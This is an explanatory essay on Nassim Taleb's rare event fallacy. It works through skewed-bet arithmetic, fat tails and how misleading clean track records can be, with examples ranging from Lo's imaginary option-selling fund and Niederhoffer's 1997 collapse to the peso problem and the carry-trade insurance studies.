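# Taleb's rare event fallacy: probability and payoff in skewed bets

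## Working out which side of a skewed bet to take

*Fooled by Randomness* (2001), by the options trader turned essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb, is about how often people mistake luck for skill in financial markets and in life. Its sixth chapter covers skewed bets, in which the possible gains and losses differ greatly in size. The chapter's best-known passage is a story about a meeting.

Taleb was working in the New York office of a large investment house when somebody at the traders' mandatory weekly discussion asked for his view of the stock market. He said there was about a 70% chance that it would go up slightly over the next week. A colleague pointed out that Taleb had just boasted of being short a very large quantity of S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on the level of an index of large American companies. A short position in them gains when the index falls and loses when it rises.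 Taleb said he had not changed his mind and now felt like selling even more. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Nassim Taleb* reprints the passage along with his explanation that a rise was more likely, but if the market went down "it could go down a lot".

The chapter makes three claims, which need different kinds of support. The first, that how often a bet wins does not determine its worth, is arithmetic. The second, that a calm record does not rule out a large loss, is about inference from data. The third is about how markets behave. Taleb held that "the rarer the event, the more undervalued it will be in price" (quoted from the book by the blog Wanderings), and this could be false even if everything else in the chapter is true. Reviewing *Fooled by Randomness* for the magazine *Risk*, the finance scholar Philippe Jorion (2001) agreed with Taleb about track records but doubted that options are generally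 cheap. Taleb's phrase "rare event fallacy" strictly refers to the second claim. According to Aure's Notes' *Chapter 5*, a reader's summary of the book, it covers any misunderstanding of risk that comes from reading past results too narrowly. People often also use it for the mistake of judging a bet by how often it wins.

To explain his answer at the meeting, Taleb asks the reader to suppose that the market has a 70% chance of going up, by 1% on average, and a 30% chance of going down, by 10% on average. Treat those averages as the only two possible results. The mode, the single most likely outcome, is then a gain of 1%. So is the median, the outcome that half the cases fall below and half above. The mean, or expected value, weights each outcome by its probability and adds them up:

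0.7 × (+1%) + 0.3 × (−10%) = 0.7% − 3% = −2.3%

Someone who holds the index gains in seven weeks out of ten but still loses 2.3% a week on average. The short seller's results are the reverse, with seven losses of 1% and three gains of 10% in a typical ten weeks. Taleb's colleagues thought he was contradicting himself because "bullish" and "bearish" each combine the probability of a move with its size.

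The figures only illustrate the arithmetic. They might describe one unusual week, but not a market over the long run, because an index that fell 10% in three weeks out of ten would lose more than two-thirds of its value in a year. At the meeting, Taleb gave a figure for the probability but not for the size of the fall.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a bet wins an amount G with probability p and otherwise loses L. Its mean is pG − (1 − p)L. Require that to be above zero, collect the terms in p, and the condition becomes:

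p > L / (G + L)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, holding the index makes money on average only if it rises more than 10 times in 11, or about 91% of the time. Taleb put the chance of a rise at 70%, so holding the index is the wrong side of the bet even though it usually wins. The same rule shows how far he could have overestimated the size of the fall. At a 70% chance of a rise, the two sides are level when the average fall is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the average rise. The short would therefore still have been the right side if falls had averaged only two and a half times the size of rises.

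When G and L are equal, the threshold is one half, so "more likely than not" is the right test. Book Summaries' *Fooled by Randomness* reports Taleb's view that people with advanced degrees in finance wrongly apply this test to skewed bets partly because much of their schooling used coin tosses and other symmetric cases, where frequency and expectation agree.

In a more lopsided example from Taleb, a gambler has 999 chances in 1,000 of winning $1 and one chance in 1,000 of losing $10,000. The wins add 99.9 cents to the mean and the loss subtracts $10, so the gambler loses $9.001 per play on average. Breaking even requires a win probability of 10,000/10,001, or about one loss in ten thousand plays, so a 99.9% chance of winning is too low, even though most people would call it a near certainty.

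A win rate like that is easy to produce. Scientific American's *The Gambling Strategy That’s Guaranteed to Make Money* describes the old casino system of betting $1, doubling the stake after every loss, and stopping at the first win, which always leaves the player $1 ahead. A player with $1,023 can cover ten bets in a row. On a fair coin, that player wins $1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and otherwise loses the whole $1,023, so the average gain is zero. On an American roulette wheel, where red comes up 18 times in 38, the player still wins $1 more than 99.8% of the time but loses about 67 cents per attempt on average. Doubling the stakes makes a roughly even bet very skewed without making it any better.

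### Rogers's options and Gould's prognosis

An option is a contract that pays out if a price passes a set level, and its buyer pays a fee called the premium. Jim Rogers, who founded the Quantum Fund with George Soros in 1973, thought buying options was a quick way to go broke. *Who is Jim Rogers?* (2013), a blog post, reproduces much of his interview with the writer Jack Schwager. In it, Rogers cites a study for the American securities regulator which found that "90 percent of all options expire as losses". He concluded that 90% of the people who sold those options must have made money, so he preferred to sell them.

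Rogers can infer sellers' results from buyers' results because, trading costs aside, what one loses the other gains. But Rogers leaves out the size of the payoffs in the remaining tenth of cases. A seller who keeps a $1 premium nine times in ten comes out ahead only if the average loss on the tenth occasion is below $9. Taleb's reply, as Book Summaries reports it, supposes that winning options return 50 times their premium on average. Someone who spends $10 on ten options, one of which wins, then gets $50 back. The example shows that the 90% figure cannot settle which side is profitable, but the 50 is an assumption, not evidence of what options actually return.

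Book Summaries reports Rogers as claiming that 90% of options expire *worthless*, which is stronger than what he told Schwager. An option can pay something and still lose its buyer money, and each partial payout lowers the multiple that the winning options must return for buyers to break even overall. Rogers also had more to go on than a base rate. He made perhaps three to five decisions a year, usually against what he saw as hysteria, and he was short both stocks and options going into the crash of October 1987. He was therefore not selling the average option, and his trading may have been sound even though his argument for it was not.

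The long tail is good news in another of the chapter's examples. In *The Median Isn't the Message*, a 1980s essay that a medical ethics journal reprinted after his death, Stephen Jay Gould (2013) describes learning in July 1982 that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer. The median survival reported in the literature was eight months after discovery. Gould suspected that most people would take this to mean they would probably be dead in eight months. As an evolutionary biologist who had spent years measuring variation in land snails, he took it to mean that half the patients live longer, and asked how much longer.

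Part of the answer lay in the shape of the distribution. Nobody can survive for less than zero months, so the shorter-lived half must all fall between zero and eight, while the longer-lived half can survive for years. If ten patients survived 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12, 20, 60 and 120 months (invented figures), the median would be eight months and the mean just over two years. The long tail here consists of extra life, so it pulls the mean above the median, whereas the long tail of losses in Taleb's trading room pulled the mean below it.

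Gould also had a reason for hope unrelated to skew. He was young, his doctors had caught the disease fairly early, and he would get excellent treatment, so he judged his chance of landing in the longer-lived half to be well above 50%. He also noted that his experimental treatment might have put him in a different distribution. He lived another 20 years and died of a different cancer, according to The Society Pages, a sociology site, but a single case can't show how long the tail was. According to The 7 Circles' *Fooled By Randomness 3*, a summary of Taleb's chapter, patients who survived past eight months often went on to live to a normal age. Gould made the more modest claim that the tail "(however small)" ran several years beyond the median.

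### When the loss has no fixed size

Taleb's 1% and 10% were averages, and an average fall of 10% can include very different weeks. A 25% chance of a 2% fall plus a 5% chance of a 50% fall also gives a 30% chance of falling, by 10% on average. The mean is still −2.3%, but most of the short seller's gains now come from one week in twenty. Taleb's retelling of the story nearly two decades later, in Taleb (2019), *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, is closer to this version. An angry manager replaces the puzzled people at the meeting, and the reason for the short is a very small probability that the market "could go down considerably".

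That paper is about the difference between a yes-or-no bet, which pays a fixed sum if something happens, and an exposure whose payoff depends on how much of it happens. Health insurance that paid one lump sum to anybody "very ill", whatever the illness, would be a yes-or-no bet and a poor way to cover medical bills. In Taleb's real-world example, Morgan Stanley took a position in 2007 against a collapse in American real estate. The position gained from a mild decline but lost heavily in a severe one, so the bank lost billions even though it was right that property would fall.

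Taleb measures the gap between the two kinds of payoff with a threshold, K. The expected loss from all events worse than K is the sum of every loss above K, each weighted by its probability. A tempting but inaccurate shortcut is to multiply the probability of passing K by K itself. The size of the error depends on the tail of the distribution, that is, on how quickly larger losses become rarer.

Under a Pareto tail with index a, the probability of a loss above x is proportional to x to the power −a. The density (the relative likelihood of a loss of exactly that size) is the rate at which this probability falls, so it is a times x to the power −a−1. Multiply by x, add up everything from K to infinity, and for any a above 1 the result is:

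expected loss above K = [a / (a − 1)] × K × (probability of passing K)

Taleb matches the "80/20" pattern, in which 20% of the people own 80% of the land, to an index of 1.16. The multiplier is then 1.16/0.16, or about 7. For a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), his paper gives much smaller corrections, which shrink as the event gets rarer.

| Chance of passing K | True loss ÷ shortcut, Gaussian | True loss ÷ shortcut, Pareto with a = 1.16 |
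|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.36 | 7.25 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.14 | 7.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.08 | 7.25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.06 | 7.25 |

If there is a 1% chance each year of damage above $1 million, the shortcut puts the expected cost at $10,000 a year. With a Gaussian, the true expected cost is about $11,400, and an insurer who used the shortcut might survive the error. With the Pareto tail, it is $72,500, which would bankrupt the insurer.

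The reason is how far losses tend to go past the threshold. Under the bell curve, a loss that passes a high K has almost certainly only just passed it. At the 1% level, about one such loss in 6,000 is twice as large as K, so K approximates the size of these losses reasonably well. Human height works this way. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of a later Taleb book puts people over seven feet at about one in a million and people over 7 feet 5 at one in a billion. Under the Pareto tail with a = 1.16, about 45% of the losses that pass K also pass 2K, about 45% of those pass 4K, and so on at every scale, so there is no typical large loss for K to approximate. Wealth behaves more like this. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are frequent and large enough to dominate the average.

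Probability and expected payoff can move in opposite directions. Taleb's example is a lognormal variable, a standard model for prices, which can never fall below zero but can rise without limit. If its mean stays at today's price while its volatility rises from 0.2 to 2, the chance of finishing above today's price drops from 46% to 16%, but the share of the mean that comes from those outcomes climbs from 54% to 84%. Taleb suggests that venture capital works the same way, with riskier projects less likely to succeed but paying more if they do. Scoring an investor in such projects by the share that succeed would be close to useless. Taleb's long dispute with the psychologist Philip Tetlock stems from a similar complaint about scoring forecasts.

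### Where the mean runs out

The most important input to this arithmetic is usually one that nobody can measure. In the earlier example, the market has a 70% chance of a 1% rise, and most falls are of 2% but a few are of 50%. If every fall were of 2%, the mean would be +0.1% and holding the index would be the better side. Shorting becomes the better side once a 50% fall has a chance of more than one in 480 per week. A trader with nine years of weekly prices has about 480 observations. If the true chance were exactly one in 480, there would be a better than one-in-three chance that those nine years contained no such fall, so a record without one would not settle whether the mean is positive or negative. Fat tails make this worse because the Pareto multiplier is so sensitive to the tail index a: it is about 4 when a is 1.3, about 7 at 1.16, and 11 at 1.1.

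The mean can also mislead when every input is known exactly. Consider a bet that returns 5% on the stake with probability 99% and loses the whole stake with probability 1%. The chance of winning is well above the break-even threshold of about 95%, and the bet earns 3.95% of the stake per play on average. But someone who stakes everything they own each time is more likely than not to be bankrupt by the 69th play. After 100 plays, the average fortune across a large crowd of such people has grown 48-fold, but 63% of them have nothing and the other 37% hold all the money. A gambler who instead stakes a tenth of their money each time and loses once in 100 plays, which is the expected number, ends up about 47% richer.

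The mean is misleading here because a bankrupt gambler can't make the later bets that were supposed to offset the loss. Taleb's 2019 paper accounts for this by counting a trader's profits only while the running total stays above a survival mark. Nero Tulip, a trader in the book, caps his losses for the same reason, accepting that he will be poorer than his bolder colleagues so that he can go on trading. Even without bankruptcy, large losses do more damage than a simple average suggests. Rogers told Schwager that if you gain 50% two years running and then lose 50%, you would have done better in a money market fund. The three returns average about 17% a year, but $100 grows to only $112.50, which is a compound return of 4% a year.

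The short position Taleb was boasting about had a limited possible gain and an unlimited possible loss, because an index can fall only to zero but can rise without limit. Charles Schwab's *Lessons Learned From Market Wizards (With Jack Schwager)* includes a notice that short selling involves "potentially unlimited risks". In the story, the short position has a positive expected payoff, but a large enough position could still have ruined Taleb if the market had jumped.

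Buying an option removes that danger because the buyer can lose only the premium. This is closer to how Taleb later ran his fund, Empirica. Marcellus' *Blowing Up*, a reprint of Malcolm Gladwell's profile of him, describes him buying options on large moves in both directions and buying more when they expired worthless. On the invented numbers from the meeting, an option that pays for any fall below today's price would pay 10% of the index three weeks in ten and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 3% on average. At a premium of 2% it is a good bet, and at 4% it is a bad one, even though it sometimes makes a large profit.

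## Judging a long winning record

An investor choosing a fund seldom knows the probabilities and payoffs needed to apply the break-even rule, and has to rely on past returns. The rare event fallacy is to assume that those returns show everything that can happen. If a bet earns a little in most months and loses a fortune in a few, its record before the first bad month looks just like that of a bet that cannot lose.

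Taleb compares judging a long winning record to drawing balls from an urn that holds mostly black balls and a few red ones. According to Book Summaries, his point is that a single red ball proves the urn contains red, while a run of black balls only very slowly builds confidence that it contains none. In markets, someone may also be changing the urn's contents during the sampling.

Two traders in the book, John and Carlos, had long winning records. According to The 7 Circles, John borrowed at 4.5% to buy bonds yielding 5.5%, and borrowed heavily to turn that thin margin into large profits. He earned his employers about $250 million over seven years, then lost more than $600 million within days in the summer of 1998. Carlos traded developing-country bonds and bought more whenever prices dipped, which worked from 1992 until 1998. He had made $80 million by then, and lost $300 million in one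 summer.

Both men were tail selling, which means earning small regular sums in return for bearing the risk of a rare large loss. Tail selling looks like skill because the profits are frequent and steady. John made about $36 million in an average year, so one $600 million loss cancelled almost 17 years of profit. If that loss had a one-in-ten chance of happening in any given year, his trade would have lost money on average, but he would still have had a 48% chance of getting through seven years unharmed.

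John's assistant calculated that a loss like his should not happen even once in a trillion trillion years. Taleb treats that figure as evidence against the model, because when a model gives an event almost no chance and the event happens, the model is almost certainly wrong. John and Carlos are characters in a book, though, so their stories are not evidence of how common such careers are.

### How much a clean record proves

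A fund that has a 99% chance of gaining 0.5% each month and a 1% chance of losing 60% loses about 0.1% a month on average, even before fees (0.99 × 0.5% − 0.01 × 60%). Its chance of avoiding the bad month for five years is 0.99 to the power 60, or 55%, and for ten years it is 30%. If 1,000 such funds opened on the same day, about 300 of them would reach their tenth anniversary without a single losing month.

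By the break-even rule, the fund is worth holding only if its monthly chance of a crash is below 0.5/60.5, or about 0.83%. A fund with exactly that chance would have a 5% chance of going 361 months without a crash. An investor who wants to rule out that rate with 95% confidence therefore needs about 30 years without a crash, which is most of a manager's career.

Measuring a small probability takes even longer than ruling one out. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, the financial economist Andrew Lo (2001) considers an event with a 5% chance of happening each year. An investor would need 475 years of history to estimate that chance with a standard error of one percentage point.

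A clean record is still some evidence that a fund is safe. Suppose an investor gives even odds to two possibilities: that the fund has no crash risk, and that it has a 1% chance of crashing each month. Five clean years are certain in the first case and have a 55% chance in the second, so the probability that the fund has the crash risk falls from 50% to 0.55/1.55, or about 35%. Ten clean years lower it to 23%, and thirty to below 3%.

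The starting odds mostly determine whether this is enough to justify buying. The investor who began at even odds would have bought with no record at all, because they put the average chance of a crash at 0.5% a month, already below the break-even rate. A sceptic who began 90% sure of the crash risk is still 83% sure after five clean years, which puts the average chance at 0.831% a month. That is just above break-even, so the sceptic should stay out for a little longer. Somebody who knows that the fund makes its money by insuring others against crashes should start by giving "no crash risk" almost no weight, and clean years will then raise that weight only a little.

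The calculation also assumes that the investor would have seen a bad record if there had been one. Lo notes that few hedge fund databases keep the histories of funds that have shut down. If a firm quietly starts five funds like the one above, there is a 98% chance that at least one will have a spotless record after five years, and the firm can advertise that one. The record is then almost useless as evidence, because the firm would nearly always have had one like it to show.

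### Lo's imaginary fund

Lo invented a hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, to show how good tail selling can look, and applied its strategy to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund starts with $10 million and regularly sells S&P 500 put options that expire within three months and pay out if the index falls by more than about 7%.

| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
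|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value of $1 | $27.21 | $3.67 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the rate on safe assets, divided by the standard deviation of the returns (a measure of how much they vary). Investors usually take a high ratio as a sign of good reward for the risk. But the ratio reflects only variation that has already occurred. Over five years without a loss, the fund in the earlier example returns 0.5% every month, so the standard deviation is zero. If cash pays less than that, the ratio is infinite.

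Lo's fund had one bad spell, losing almost a third of its value in August and September 1998, when Russia's default upset markets around the world. It then gained 27% in October and 23% in November and finished the year up 87%, which an investor could easily have mistaken for proof that it could survive a crisis. But the period Lo used begins four years after the crash of October 1987. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, anyone who uses this strategy for long enough will eventually suffer a fall that wipes out all their capital.

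### Why fees attract tail sellers

Lo's figures leave out the manager's pay. A typical hedge fund charges 2% of its assets each year plus 20% of any profit above a benchmark, and the manager keeps past fees after a crash. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) calculate what these terms are worth to a manager with no skill.

A fund manager named Oz raises $100 million and sells 111 contracts. Each pays its buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance happens during the year, such as an unusually large rise in the S&P 500. The buyers pay a fair price of $100,000 per contract, and Oz puts all the money into Treasury bills at 4%. Nine times in ten, the event does not happen and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million. If it does happen, Oz pays out $111 million and his investors have $4.5 million left. Before fees, the fund earns on average roughly what Treasury bills alone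 would have paid. Oz has a 59% chance of closing the fund after five years without the event ever happening, and his expected earnings over that period are more than $19 million.

The same trick can imitate almost any record. If a fair bet either multiplies the money by some number or loses it all, the chance of winning is one divided by that number. Beating a benchmark by 3% a year for ten years multiplies the money by 1.34 relative to the benchmark, so an unskilled manager can fake it with probability 1/1.34, or 74%. Faking 10% a year for ten years works only 39% of the time. The modest, steady outperformance that appeals to cautious investors is therefore the easiest kind to fake.

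Changing the contract helps less than one might expect. Suppose the manager is paid only at the end of the ten years, and receives 20% of the accumulated excess return. If the benchmark doubles over that time, a manager who fakes an excess return of 3% a year on a $100 million fund has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million, and otherwise gets nothing and owes nothing.

Any contract with a penalty for failure that keeps out the faker also keeps out the skilled manager. Suppose a manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund crashes. A manager who can beat the benchmark by 3% a year gives up $3.44 million of extra profit by leaving that money on deposit for ten years, so will want a fee of more than $3.44 million. The faker collects the fee 74% of the time and loses the deposit 26% of the time, and so breaks even at a fee of 0.256 × $10 million / 0.744, which is also $3.44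 million. A larger deposit raises both figures by the same amount.

This proof applies to fakers who care only about their average winnings, and a large enough deposit might still deter a risk-averse one. It also assumes that investors judge managers by returns alone. The later, published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that postponing bonuses or clawing them back will not stop the gaming unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies. The proof does not show how many managers game their fees. Foster and Young cite research finding that many stock-picking hedge funds had returns resembling those of put sellers, but they add that the managers may not have intended this.

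### Niederhoffer in 1997 and Point Bonita in 2025

Victor Niederhoffer, who had a doctorate in finance, based his trades on statistical tests of past prices. His returns averaged 35% a year for 15 years, according to Gopinath's *The Re-education of Victor Niederhoffer* (2006). He told Patel, in *The iconoclast of Brooklyn*, that he had not lost money for any customer in the nearly two decades before 1997.

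In 1997 he bet heavily on Thai stocks. Thailand let its currency fall that July, and *How to Lose Money in Derivatives* (Lleo and Ziemba, 2014) reports that the losses cut his fund from $120 million to $70 million. He also sold a large number of put options on S&P 500 futures, including many that would pay out only if the index was below 830 in November. He sold these for roughly $4 to $6 each. By 22 October they were trading at 60 cents, so he had already made most of the profit they could bring him.

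The following Monday, after a slump in Hong Kong, S&P 500 futures fell 7%. On Tuesday morning they fell another 3%, to 876. That was still well above 830, but fear of a further fall drove the price of the puts to about $16. Niederhoffer could not meet his broker's demand for more cash, so the broker closed his positions. Lleo and Ziemba put the fund's final value at about minus $20 million, while Gopinath reports that Niederhoffer ended up owing the broker $2 million. By the end of the week the index was back at around 976, and the puts later expired worthless, so he lost the fund even though the event he had bet against never happened.

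Taleb, quoted in FutureBlind's *The Blow-Up Artist*, thinks Niederhoffer went wrong by relying on the statement "The market has never done this before". This doesn't quite fit, because the market had done something much worse in October 1987, when the S&P 500 lost more than a fifth of its value in a day. Lleo and Ziemba blame the size of his bets. Investors who had sold similar puts on the index itself had to put up far more cash as security, so they took smaller positions, held them through the panic and kept their premiums. On this view, anybody who looked could see the risk of a crash, but Niederhoffer's long record concealed how much he had bet against one. Even Sol Waksman, one of his investors, who ran a firm that tracked hedge fund performance, told Gopinath, "I wasn't fully aware of the risks he was taking."

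Niederhoffer later started another fund, Matador. By April 2006 it had returned an average of 41% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 2.81, well above that of Lo's imaginary fund, but it failed in 2007.

An ordinary bond is a way to sell tails without options because, as the blog Macroresilience points out, it pays a little regularly and occasionally loses a lot. Point Bonita Capital, a fund run by the investment bank Jefferies, financed companies' unpaid invoices. Its April 2025 investor letter reported gains in 100% of months, and Bloomberg's *Jefferies’ Fund Boasted Perfect Record Before First Brands Crash* (2025) reports annual gains of between 7.56% and 9.38%. The fund had a large exposure to the car-parts company First Brands, which went bankrupt that September. Point Bonita started in 2019, so its perfect record covered about six years. A fund with a 1% chance of crashing each month has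 a roughly even chance of going six years without a crash.

### Finding the loss before it happens

An investor who wants to know about losses that have not happened yet has to start from what the fund holds now. Lo's paper contains a position that shows how much this can reveal. On 20 December 1991, with the S&P 500 at 387, Capital Decimation Partners sold 2,300 put contracts with a set level of 360, for premiums of about $1.06 million. The index then rose, and the fund reported a gain of 8.1% for its first month. The same position would have produced very different results if the index had fallen by the time the options expired:

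| Fall in the index by expiry | Result for the fund, as a share of its $10 million |
|---|---|
| 5% | +11% |
| 10% | −16% |
| 15% | −61% |
| 20% | −105% |

So a fall the size of October 1987's would have destroyed the fund on its first trade. The table also understates the risk, because it assumes that the fund could hold on until expiry. Niederhoffer could not, and getting out during a panic is expensive. In August 2024, according to Institutional Investor's *When a Remarkably Consistent Fund Fails*, the gap between buying and selling prices for S&P 500 options jumped from around $1 to $180 before the market opened. By then, the fund described in the article had already lost more than 20%.

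The size of the imagined fall matters. Many firms use value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only, say, 5% of the time. The fund that loses 60% in one month out of 100 shows no loss by that measure, even if whoever calculates it knows the true odds.

A list of holdings may not be enough either. Lo describes a second imaginary fund that owns no options and only trades shares, buying as the price falls and selling as it rises. In one week the price of a share drops from $40.25 to $36.50, and the fund's holding goes from 5,850 shares to 33,013. These trades copy the payoff of having sold a put option, though they look like ordinary bargain hunting. An investor would struggle to notice the pattern if it were spread across 500 different shares. The test therefore has to cover what the manager will do as prices fall, as well as what the fund owns today.

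It also helps to know who will bear the loss. Lleo and Ziemba cite Kouwenberg and Ziemba's finding that performance fees encourage excessive risk, but much less so when managers have at least 30% of their own money in the fund. Foster and Young put less weight on such stakes because a manager can offset them with private trades elsewhere. Sometimes the loss falls on people outside the fund. Macroresilience argues that banks have good reason to sell protection against disasters if they expect the government to rescue them when one occurs.

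A large personal stake may discourage a con artist, but it won't stop a manager who believes in the trade. John had $14 million of his $16 million fortune in his own trades, which he enlarged with borrowed money, and Niederhoffer had to mortgage his house and sell his antique silver collection.

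## Checking whether rare losses are fairly priced

An insurer that pays out after a hurricane may still have charged enough, and so may an option seller who goes bankrupt in a crash. It depends on whether the premium covers the average payout. Suppose an option pays $100 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise, so its average payout is $1. Someone who sells it for 80 cents loses 20 cents on average, while someone who sells it for $1.50 makes 50 cents. Both sellers make money 99 times in 100 and have no losses on record until the event happens. Taleb's first two claims hold at either price.

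His third claim is that the real price is more like 80 cents, and that the discount grows as the event gets rarer. If a 1% chance sells for 80% of its average payout, a 0.1% chance would sell for an even smaller share. The book does not test this. Steve LeCompte, who reviewed the 2004 edition for the research site CXO Advisory, found no quantitative analysis in it showing that bets on rare events earn excess returns.

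Paying more than the average payout can be reasonable. Homeowners do this when they buy fire insurance, because the money arrives when they need it most, and investors may pay extra for protection against a crash for the same reason. Evidence that option sellers profit in the long run would therefore count against Taleb without showing that the buyers are foolish.

### Twenty-two calm years in Mexico

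From 1954 until August 1976, Mexico held the peso at 8 US cents. Peso deposits nevertheless came to pay more interest than dollar deposits, as if savers expected the peso to fall. An economist testing the market in 1975 might have concluded that the savers were irrational, because the peso had not yet fallen. When Mexico gave up the peg the next year, the peso lost 46% of its value.

Kenneth Rogoff, in an unpublished 1977 paper, and William Krasker, in a 1980 article, were among the first to write about what became known as the peso problem. This is the error of estimating average returns from a period in which a feared rare event happened not to occur. The Philadelphia Fed (2000) explains that asset prices reflect unlikely outcomes as well as likely ones, so a market can look flawed when it is not.

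Suppose peso deposits paid five percentage points a year more than dollar deposits, and a devaluation would cost the saver 46%. By the break-even rule, the two deposits are equally good if the chance of a devaluation is 5/51, or about 10% a year. Even then, the chance of going 22 years without one is about 10%. If the true chance of a devaluation were only 5% a year, peso savers would be earning a generous premium, and the chance of 22 years without one would be 32%. Going 22 years without a devaluation is therefore about three times as likely at the lower rate, but that is not enough evidence to establish which rate is correct.

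The devaluation doesn't show whether the risk was fairly priced either. A saver who earned the extra 5% a year for all 22 years and then lost 46% would have finished 58% ahead of one who kept dollars, while a saver who started five years before the devaluation would have finished 31% behind.

Taleb also discusses the peso problem in *Fooled by Randomness*, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Economists took the high interest rate as a sign that savers remembered the risk and were charging for it. In Taleb's version, a long calm attracts traders who like the interest and have forgotten the last devaluation. They lose everything in the next one, and newcomers with no memory of it replace them. Both accounts fit the same history, so choosing between them requires evidence on whether the interest was high enough to make up for the risk.

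### Insuring the carry trade

Peso savers were making a version of the carry trade, in which an investor borrows in a currency with a low interest rate and lends in one with a high rate. The investor profits as long as the exchange rate doesn't move against them by more than the gap between the two rates. In *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (2008, revised 2010), Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues asked whether these profits compensate investors for the risk of a disaster that happens not to appear in the data.

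An equal mix of carry trades in 20 currencies earned an average of 4.8% a year between 1976 and July 2009. American stocks earned 5.8% above the safe interest rate, but their returns varied about three times as much. The carry trade's worst month was March 1991, when it lost 8.9%. During the financial crisis, it fell 10.7% from its peak in July 2008, while stocks fell by more than half.

To look for the missing disaster, the researchers insured the trades. With each loan in a foreign currency, the imaginary investor also bought an option to sell that currency at close to the current price, which limited the loss. If the profits were a reward for bearing crashes, insuring against crashes should eliminate them. The options data covered six currencies from February 1987 to April 2009. Over that period, insurance cut the average return from 3.0% to 1.6% a year, and trading costs would have reduced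 it to about 1.2%.

So insurance took nearly half the profit, although the difference between the two returns was not statistically significant. The insured trade also moved with the stock market more than the uninsured one. Adjusting for standard measures of stock-market risk left the insured trade with a profit statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the uninsured trade with a large unexplained profit. Burnside and colleagues conclude that the uninsured trade's profit reflects a peso problem.

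The disaster they infer is peculiar because it involves only a small loss. Both the insured and uninsured trades have to be worthwhile to investors, so their losses in the disaster should be proportional to their profits in normal times. The insured trade loses about 1.05% in a bad month. The uninsured trade earns roughly twice as much in normal months, so it should lose about 2%. That is much less than the loss from a Mexican devaluation, and the 20-currency portfolio had lost more in several ordinary months. For such a small loss to justify the profits, investors would have to value a dollar in the disaster month about 106 times as much as a dollar in a normal one, if the disaster has a 1.4% chance of happening each year, as the researchers assume.

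They acknowledge that their method can always produce a pair of numbers that fits. As a check, they repeated the calculation for stocks and got a multiple of 82, which is close to the first estimate given the uncertainty in both. That makes the result more credible, but it can't show whether investors are right to value those dollars so highly or are just frightened. In either case, investors are charging heavily for a rare loss, which is the economists' version of the peso problem and not Taleb's.

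One result in the paper's footnotes supports Taleb's view more. Jakub Jurek insured the carry trade with options that pay out only after a larger fall, and found that the trade remained clearly profitable. Protection against large currency moves therefore cost little compared with the trade's profits. This could mean that sellers were undercharging, or that little of the profit was compensation for crash risk.

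### Ilmanen and Taleb in the *Financial Analysts Journal*

Antti Ilmanen's *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?* (2012) surveyed evidence from many markets. It covered investments that resemble insurance, which pay out in a catastrophe, and investments that resemble lottery tickets, which occasionally pay a great deal. Ilmanen found "unambiguous" evidence that selling both kinds had earned money over the long run and that buying them had done poorly.

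Taleb replied in the same journal the following year (Taleb and Ilmanen, 2013, *Letters to the Editor*). He objected first that Ilmanen left out the 1987 stock market crash. He gave the extreme example of an option that pays only if the market moves by more than 20 standard deviations. He calculated that such a move would return 230,000 times the option's daily cost to its owner, so a seller would need more than 2,000 years of data without such a crash before calling the sale safe.

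The figure can be reconstructed from the seller's break-even rate. At 252 trading days a year, 230,000 days of premiums take 913 years to collect, so the seller breaks even if the crash comes once in 913 years. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about three times as long, or 2,700 years. Taleb's less extreme example is an option at 12 standard deviations, which pays 5,000 times its daily cost. The seller of that option breaks even at one crash every 20 years, so about 60 years of data would be enough. His objection is therefore much stronger for the most remote events than for those that are merely rare.

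These multiples also depend on the price the buyer paid. If sellers charged ten times as much for the 20-standard-deviation option, the same crash would return 23,000 times its daily cost, and the buyer would need one crash every 91 years to break even. A huge multiple shows that an option is cheap compared with its largest payout, but the option is underpriced only if that payout comes often enough. A few decades of data can't show that buying is profitable if it takes 2,000 years of data to show that selling is safe.

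Taleb answers that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Airports screen passengers without evidence that any of them is a terrorist, because letting one on board would do so much harm. This is a good reason not to sell remote options in large amounts, but a buyer can't use it to work out how much to pay for them.

Taleb's second objection is that Ilmanen counted the carry trade as tail selling but ignored bank lending, which is another form of it. The International Monetary Fund put the losses of 2008 at more than $5 trillion, and Taleb says those losses would cancel every gain from tail selling in the history of economics. Bank loans belong in the comparison, but so does all the interest banks have earned on them, and Taleb gives no figure for that.

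He also criticises Ilmanen's use of the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the S&P 500. The payoff on the VIX depends roughly on the square of volatility, so comparing average volatilities can make it look as if a buyer overpaid when the buyer actually made a profit. Suppose a buyer pays for volatility of 10% in two successive periods and gets 4% in the first and 15% in the second. The average is only 9.5%, but the squares of 4 and 15 average 120.5, compared with 100 for the price paid, so the buyer makes a profit.

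Options with strikes far from the market price can also become much more expensive without a crash. When implied volatility quadruples, an option with a strike at the market price becomes four times as valuable, while Taleb calculates that one with a strike 15 standard deviations away becomes about 3,300 times as valuable. Niederhoffer lost his fund through this kind of price increase. Taleb says the VIX has quadrupled at least six times in 25 years.

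But Taleb agrees with Ilmanen about a large part of the market. He writes that options that pay out for any move away from today's price are "patently expensive", and he used to sell them. The VIX mostly reflects these options, which is one reason he says it reveals little about the tails.

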